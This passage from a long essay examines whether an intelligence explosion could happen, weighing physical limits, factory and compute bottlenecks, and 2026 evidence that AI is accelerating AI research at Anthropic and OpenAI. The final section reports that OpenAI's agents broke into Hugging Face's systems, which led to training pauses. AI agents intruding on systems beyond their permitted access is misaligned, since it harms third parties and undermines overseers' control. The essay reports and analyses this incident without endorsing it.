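Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each operation. If one operation erases about a thousand bits, which is a rough guess for a low-precision multiplication, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Engineers could halve the energy per operation nearly 18 times before reaching that minimum.

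A data centre that uses a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, could run 1.4 million of these chips. They would match the computing power of about 14,000 brains, by Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations a second for a brain. At Landauer's limit, the same gigawatt would match about 3.5 billion brains. Engineers would probably meet other obstacles before reaching that limit, such as leaking electrons and the cost of new factories. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and computers that erase less could in principle do better.

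Growth towards such a ceiling need not slow early. If energy efficiency followed Modis's preferred S-curve, with Landauer's limit as the ceiling, engineers could improve it about 24,000-fold before its growth was even 10 percent slower than a pure exponential.

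## The objection that factories and experiments set the pace

Physics allows computers thousands of times better than today's, but somebody has to build each one before it can help design the next. Without assemblers, that means waiting for mines, machine tools, chip plants and laboratory trials. A superintelligence might design a chip factory in a day and then wait three years for it to open. If so, the slowest steps would limit the rate of progress, however fast the thinking gets.

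### What a slow step costs

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 for thinking and 10 for a test in a laboratory. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so it can run at most ten times faster. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share b of the work keeps its old speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

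1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If b is 10 percent, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project 9.9 times faster, and thinking a million times faster adds almost nothing more.

Vaccine makers met this limit in 2020. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus, and American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. Nearly all of that time was spent on manufacturing and trials, so an instant design would have saved only two days. But people can also shorten the slow part of a process if they want the result badly enough. New vaccines had usually taken years, and this one was faster because companies ran stages of testing at the same time and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

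A slow step also changes the kind of growth. In Yudkowsky's series, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If a tenth of those two years is factory time that never shrinks, every doubling takes at least about two and a half months, so growth settles into an exponential and never reaches infinity. But at that pace a thousandfold improvement takes about two years, compared with twenty at the original pace. The objection can therefore rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense and still allow one defined by speed.

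### Substitutes, complements and weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that more thinking can't replace factory or laboratory time, but sometimes it can, as when aircraft engineers use simulations instead of wind-tunnel tests. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, a cost-minimizing firm uses σ percent more of it relative to the other. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

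*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* splits research into mental work and a physical part, which covers manual labour and equipment. About 70 percent of American research spending goes on labour, so the paper gives mental work a weight of 0.7 and the physical part 0.3. The table shows how total research effort changes with those weights if mental work increases a thousandfold and the physical part stays the same.

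| σ | Research effort rises by a factor of | With unlimited mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 126 | no limit |
| 2 | about 500 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. The paper assumes σ = 1, which allows research to speed up indefinitely without new equipment. A modest change in σ reduces a 126-fold increase to a threefold one.

In weak-link models, production consists of many complementary tasks, so the tasks done worst limit total output. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces these models to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of 1993. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* even though every other part was working.

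Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In their account, machines could in principle replace people in producing ideas and so cause a growth singularity. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that sectors that are hard to improve still limit growth. The economist William Baumol described the reason in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day, so concerts get more expensive relative to factory goods, which keep getting cheaper. As with cheap computing in Nordhaus's analysis, the tasks that machines take over become a small part of total spending, so further progress in them adds little to growth.

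Charles Jones has since applied this reasoning to the separate steps of research. In a 2026 model with Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the slow improvement of human labour still holds back growth.

These results depend on some essential task staying slow. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical work, which has often been harder to automate than reasoning. A high cost of automation is enough to keep people in physical jobs if computing power is limited, but if it grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a growth explosion in finite time even when tasks are strong complements. In its model, work on one task produces data that never wears out and helps machines do that task better and learn others.

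These models all describe idealized economies and use the same arithmetic. They differ in whether automation eventually reaches every essential task. The robots now in use do only a small part of physical work, so they don't show whether it will.

### The 2008 debate about local manufacture

A single project might also escape the slow steps by doing its own manufacturing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help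 his team build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in a post called "Total Nano Domination". Someone in Engelbart's position could improve his own software, but he had to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and nothing he did made either better or cheaper. The owner of a molecular factory could use it to make its own parts and solar cells, so each improvement would help produce the next. In Yudkowsky's example, a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because the computing industry depends on chip factories, but a molecular factory with a library of finished designs perhaps would.

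He did not think nanotechnology had to produce a sudden winner, because machines can be partly self-copying. A factory that makes 99 percent of its own parts still has to buy the last chip. If that chip accounts for 1 percent of the cost, the same budget pays for a hundred times as many factories, but after that their number can grow only as fast as the supplier delivers chips. Amdahl's law applies here too, but to parts instead of time. A week's lead in copying also would not give a week's lead in weapons, because people would still have to design the weapons and get them working. Yudkowsky had found the assumptions in Drexler's *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a failed part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects.

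He worried more about molecular computers running copies of human minds. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a brain could do nearly a year of thinking in 50 minutes, so even a short lead could grow. If the copied minds arrived before molecular computers and ran at a hundredth of human speed, the lead would matter very little.

Hanson's answer, "Dreams of Autarky", came from an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and so did a small tribe, but modern economies became rich by dividing the work among a huge number of specialists. Besides controlling atoms, Drexler's factory would have to automate all of manufacturing in one device, including quality control, waste handling and repairs. Hanson thought this would require artificial intelligence far beyond anything then available.

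"Whither Manufacturing?" argues that production does not always become more local as technology improves, though people may expect it to because personal computers replaced large shared ones. In plants that process bulk materials, output grows roughly with volume, while the cost of the machinery grows with surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs only about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Cheap molecular manufacturing might likewise be done in a few large plants that sell to everyone.

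Without assemblers, Hanson has the stronger argument, and Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports him. A company with the best AI still buys chips that other firms make using printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, and its competitors can buy the next generation of chips too. Software is the exception, because a leading project can run a better program on chips it already has, with almost no supply chain to wait for.

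### Three feedback loops for AI

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, distinguished three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips.

The three loops have very different delays. Software can improve without new hardware, although training a new system currently takes months. A better chip design has to be manufactured, which typically takes about three months for a batch of advanced chips. Producing many more chips requires new plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

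The objection from factories therefore applies much more strongly to the production loop than to the software loop. How much the software loop could achieve alone depends on how inefficient present software is. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* compares the computing needed to train an AI system with the computing a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, and suggests that training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient before reaching physical limits. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how operations in a computer compare with operations in a brain.

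### Robots that build robots

Factories might also speed up. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could happen in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, minute by minute if necessary, and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. In the second, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots and the factories that make them. In the third, machines shrink until they become nanotechnology of the kind Drexler proposed. This account places assemblers in the last stage of the runaway, which many Extropians had expected them to start.

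The second stage is a copying loop. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run everything, the number of robots could double in about a year, but that in practice doubling would take a few years, rather than months or decades. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

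They expect the doubling time to fall as producers gain experience. Across the American economy, output has to double about three times before costs halve. If robots follow the same pattern, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. About thirty doublings would turn the present 100,000 humanoid robots into 100 trillion, as many as could run on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. All thirty would take six years, with the last ones taking less than a day each.

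Biology provides a check on such numbers. Bacteria can double their numbers in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar thought them too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that days or weeks is a reasonable upper limit on how fast the number of robots could double.

A commenter asked why anyone should expect evolution to have found the fastest possible machine. Davidson conceded that "upper bound" was wrong. A superintelligence might design something that copies itself faster than a fly, but flies cannot make computers or steel, and a machine that makes them might need longer to copy itself. The comparison with flies shows that complicated physical things can double quickly, but it shows little about machines that have to reproduce a whole economy. The learning curve is weak evidence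 too. With the most favourable rate in the range considered, the final doubling time is less than a second, which suggests that nobody should extend the curve so far.

Other readers objected that robots need energy and raw materials, whose prices would rise steeply. A solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it. If all that energy went into making more panels, their number could double no faster than every eight months. One reply was that duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, doubles in a few days, so better technology might shorten this time. Davidson himself raised the problem that the estimates assume people reinvest all output. At present they reinvest about a fifth, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

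### What the input-output tables show

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, made a more careful estimate from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more machinery. John von Neumann, whose remark about a singularity opened this history, had worked out how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it produces. Normally a shortage of workers keeps economies far below that rate. Binder assumed that AI can do all human work, using robots for the physical tasks, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

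The doubling times below come from the first part of his longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that factories run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops. Each row adds a cost to the ones above it.

| Costs included | Doubling time, in months |
|---|---|
| Materials, machinery and buildings, with free labour | 10 |
| Robots and computing to replace the workers | 10.5 |
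| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 |
| Consumption by households | 26 |

Robots add little delay because they are cheap compared with the people they would replace. A robot that costs $30,000 and works day and night, doing the job of someone paid $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. The calculation assumes no research, so it would hold even if new ideas became impossible to find.

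Doubling once a year is still about 30,000 times slower than Drexler's assembler, which was supposed to copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Thirty-six doublings would take ten hours at Drexler's rate and 36 years at one doubling a year. However, the industrial economy already exists, while Drexler's first machine would have been too small to see. Ten doublings, or about ten years, would make industry a thousand times its present size.

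Production methods could change as well. In the third part of the study, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need and allows factories to use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also brings back older methods, because factories in 1947 used more workers but less machinery per ton of output. With these changes, the economy doubles every four to eight months.

Much faster growth is difficult because of construction delays. If equipment makes a times its own value in new equipment each year, and each new piece needs τ years before it starts work, the growth rate g satisfies

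g · e^(g·τ) = a

and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

| Value of new equipment made each year, relative to the equipment that makes it | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 253 days | 360 days |
| 10 times | 25 days | 95 days |
| 100 times | 2.5 days | 44 days |

Making factories a hundred times more productive makes growth a hundred times faster if there is no delay, but only about eight times faster if there is a six-month delay. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and robots working day and night could presumably build one faster. But concrete still takes time to harden, and a new chip plant takes time to go from making mostly faulty chips to mostly good ones. Doublings within hours would require machines that don't depend on such steps, and assemblers are the main candidate.

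Binder's reply to the weak-link argument uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to that one, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. If production doubled every year, they would have a little over four years. This is a good answer unless the remaining tasks need rare skills that the freed workers can't learn quickly.

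Chip making is the most likely place for such a weak link. A commenter on the first part of the study had assumed that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be the hardest part, though he thought it unlikely to prevent fast growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. This limit is about 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects it to rise as suppliers respond.

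Binder's figures assume an economy already reorganized to make machinery, which he thinks would take several years. They also assume an AI that can do everything people do, which he says does not yet exist. The person who posted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the work proves an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That is right, but the objection from factories was that such an explosion is impossible. Ordinary machines could apparently double industry in a year or two if robots could run it all, whereas the fastest doubling of the world economy so far took about 15 years.

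### Whether better researchers can do without more computing

The software loop doesn't need factories, but it still needs experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run. If research labour and computing power are complements, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run their tests.

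*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the condition for a runaway depends on whether research labour and computing are substitutes or complements. In the longer growth equation, λ measures how much extra researchers add and φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If labour and computing are substitutes, AI that does all the research causes a runaway when λ + φ is above 1, the same condition as when the equation leaves out computing. If they are complements, a runaway requires φ alone to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then run away even with a fixed number of human researchers.

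The estimate of σ comes from data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If a company can easily replace people with computing, it should respond by buying much more computing per employee. The companies did so, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, computing and people are strong substitutes.

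But AI models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support either a runaway or a complete bottleneck, depending on whether raw computing or these large experiments are counted.

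The data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, are too limited to show which estimate is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing each used for research. According to one press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, since it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

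The right way to count also depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. A constant advantage does not change the conditions for a runaway, but if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, they would in effect be substituting thought for computing power.

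A year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others. It still lists computing for experiments as only a possible bottleneck. Some models of runaway self-improvement leave it out, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where the omission is explicit.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the trade-off more directly by giving AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip and could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same AI programmer ran everyone's experiments, so coding skill made no difference. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human results with less than half the computing, an advantage of 2.3 times (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

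Better judgement can replace some computing, and the models' judgement is improving quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the computing advantage of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the results, regardless of the computing used, had doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The problems were also small and chosen to give quick feedback. An experiment on the largest models can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody has shown that good judgement saves as much computing at that scale.

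Computing power may not be what limits less capable research agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI agent wrote research papers on eight topics, first with ordinary graphics cards and then with eight faster H100 chips. The papers' average rating fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which the study attributes to badly designed experiments. The ratings came from automated reviewers, which tend to score papers too highly, but that would not hide a large improvement. Faster chips will matter more once agents choose better experiments.

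## How strongly AI now speeds up AI research

Researchers at AI companies now use each model to write code and run experiments for the next one. This is the design loop that Clemmensen and Vinge described, running on ordinary chips and without assemblers. AI development is therefore the best test so far of whether such a loop keeps accelerating.

Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model to its successors. Others reserve it for progress that needs no people, or for growth faster than exponential.

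In a runaway, the speed-up would keep growing even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes a similar test, in which each system has to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains have to continue with each new system. If AI doubles the pace of research once and the pace then stays there, that is only another of Clemmensen's thresholds.

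A high share of machine-written code does not pass this test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. But compilers, which translate programmers' text into processor instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades without starting a runaway. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

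Nobody has been able to observe AI's effect on the speed of AI research in isolation, because AI companies keep adding staff and chips, which could also contribute to any measured speed-up. Estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggest that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

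### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" work at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it at level 5.

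Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. If those models overestimate what Claude contributed, the index is too high, and outsiders cannot check whether they do. Even accurate ratings would measure how people and machines divide the work, not how fast research advances. Suppose researchers complete 100 tasks a week, and agents then take on 35 small extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The agents now lead 26 percent of the work, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking the extent of automation separately from its effects on progress.

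OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organization, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 days for each day of human labour. The median researcher was by then using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at customer prices. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, because agents had become good at such problems.

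But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and over half of their successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but they had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

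### Smaller gains outside the companies

AI agents made only small gains in a test run outside the AI companies. The test was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version. The models found cheap gains at first but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars.

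*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples in an orchard, while people still have to climb for the rest. The comparison suggests that each new model could bring a brief burst of progress. A runaway depends on whether the next model can make much harder improvements, which the comparison leaves open.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for such tests. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess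 of about 1.55 times instead, with low confidence. Both figures are estimates, and Redwood, which works on AI safety, made its own from outside Anthropic.

### Why the loop may not yet sustain itself

Estimates like these can show roughly whether the loop meets the condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing:

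r × (research effort gained per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from better software) > 1

Cunningham and his co-authors set r at 1 because both the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it have roughly tripled each year. Software is more efficient if it takes less computing to train a model of a given ability. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate, from how scores rise with training computing, that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

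The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15 percent. With r at 1, research effort must double for efficiency to double again, and gains of that size over 4.5 points would roughly double it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

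The actual gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, nobody had firm evidence that AI sped up engineering. If productivity had since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point would correspond to a gain of about 9 percent. The table applies the same formula to other values.

| Gain in research productivity over the 16 points | Strength of the loop (it sustains itself above 1) |
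|---|---|
| 1.55 times, the guess by Redwood Research | 0.18 |
| 4 times, the estimate by Anthropic's staff | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 1.0 |

The first two figures are probably still too high, because they treat a gain in people's productivity as a gain in all research effort, which also includes computing for experiments.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point is probably rising. One sign they cite is OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In their July note, the two METR researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

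The loop could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose that training a model needs two processes that each take half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, which the paper calls a growth spurt. To avoid the slowdown, AI would have to start improving the other process too.

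Better software may also need bigger computers. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in AI methods had helped large training runs more than small ones. If improvements always work this way, AI researchers confined to today's chips would eventually stop making progress. But people may have found these methods because they expected ever larger computers, and an AI that had to work with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods.

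AI could also get much better at improving AI without improving as quickly at everything else. Computers learn most easily from tasks whose results they can check immediately, such as speeding up a program. AI could therefore improve its own software at an accelerating rate while medicine and manufacturing changed much more slowly.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so the company could sustain an acceleration that its software alone could not. That loop is slower because selling the product and building the chips take time.

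### Naam's case and the answer from inside Anthropic

Ramez Naam, who had asked the Extropians about physical limits in 1997, argued in September 2026 that the feedback is much too weak for a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The strength of 0.18 in the first row of the table is similarly low and would have to rise between five- and sixfold.

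Much of Naam's evidence came from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. Naam calculated that they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes unaided 80 percent of the time, and that their performance in July was no better than in the first seven months as a whole. On METR's benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same 80 percent success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam acknowledged that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thought the gap was too large to be explained by that alone.

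These records are good evidence that agents cannot yet run a research project alone, but weaker evidence about speed, because an agent that needs help can still save a lot of time. If a researcher spends half an hour correcting an agent on a task that would otherwise take the researcher six hours, the researcher can get through 12 times as many tasks. Faster agents would not increase that figure, because each task would still take half an hour of the researcher's time. A large speed-up is possible with agents like these, but a runaway would need agents that take less and less of people's time.

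Naam made a further argument in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October. In the experiments he reviewed, larger groups of agents solved more problems in a given time, but adding agents soon stopped helping with harder problems. In the longer growth equation, this means a low λ, the exponent for the effect of extra researchers. This finding weakens the argument that AI would speed up research mainly because people can make copies of it. Naam had little data, and future systems may learn better ways to divide up hard problems.

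The economist Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress as a whole had not sped up. The best answer to this came on 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

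Software research may have sped up by more than a factor of two. Across the industry, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so more than half of past progress came from compute. If those proportions hold for Anthropic and its compute kept growing at the old rate, software had to improve about three times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed.

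METR's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in September. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanies the model, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, which is just under twofold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the system card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times, and a later card's estimate, for the model Haiku 5.5, as about 1.7. METR's estimate is 1.9. The estimates rose because people had more data, so they do not show how the pace changed between September and November. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

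Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several other weaknesses. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more than statistical error, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about it several times.

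Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That motive is reasonable, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic number it collected, which came from informal polls in October. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That would be enough to sustain the loop in the table, except that the internal models presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raises the gain required.

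The report is still the strongest evidence so far that the design loop matters, because it concerns the pace of progress and not only the amount of work machines do. At least for Anthropic, it undermines Naam's claim that nothing had sped up. It does not show a runaway, because Anthropic's staff and computing were growing throughout, and one doubling could be the start of a runaway, a growth spurt or a single step to a faster steady pace. If the loop is running away, the pace should keep rising over the next few years even if staff and computing don't grow any faster.

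Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects the speedup to grow. He compares AI research to mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at four-digit addition to producing what OpenAI says is a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In both fields, he argues, persistence uncovers many easy gains that people have missed. The comparison is fair for work like the NanoGPT contest, where an agent can test an idea with little compute. It is less convincing for choosing the design of a very large model, because a full-sized training run takes months, while a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

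Naam has not changed his mind. In November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reported that OpenAI's agents could handle longer research tasks than in June, but that task length had grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Others moved their forecasts earlier after the METR report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. Both sides could be right about the present, since agents that still need frequent help may already have doubled the pace of research at one company.

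### Whether competition rules out stopping

Vinge argued that competition would keep the work going even if every government feared the result, but in 2026 the leading companies stopped some of it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Anthropic reported in August that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in late September. No law required these pauses, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Competition therefore does not prevent a company from stopping briefly when it is alarmed by its own systems. But the pauses were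 partial, and the work moved elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59 percent in a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in September, during the investigation that found his own company moving twice as fast as before. Vinge claimed that nobody could prevent a singularity for good, and pauses of a few weeks are too short to refute that.
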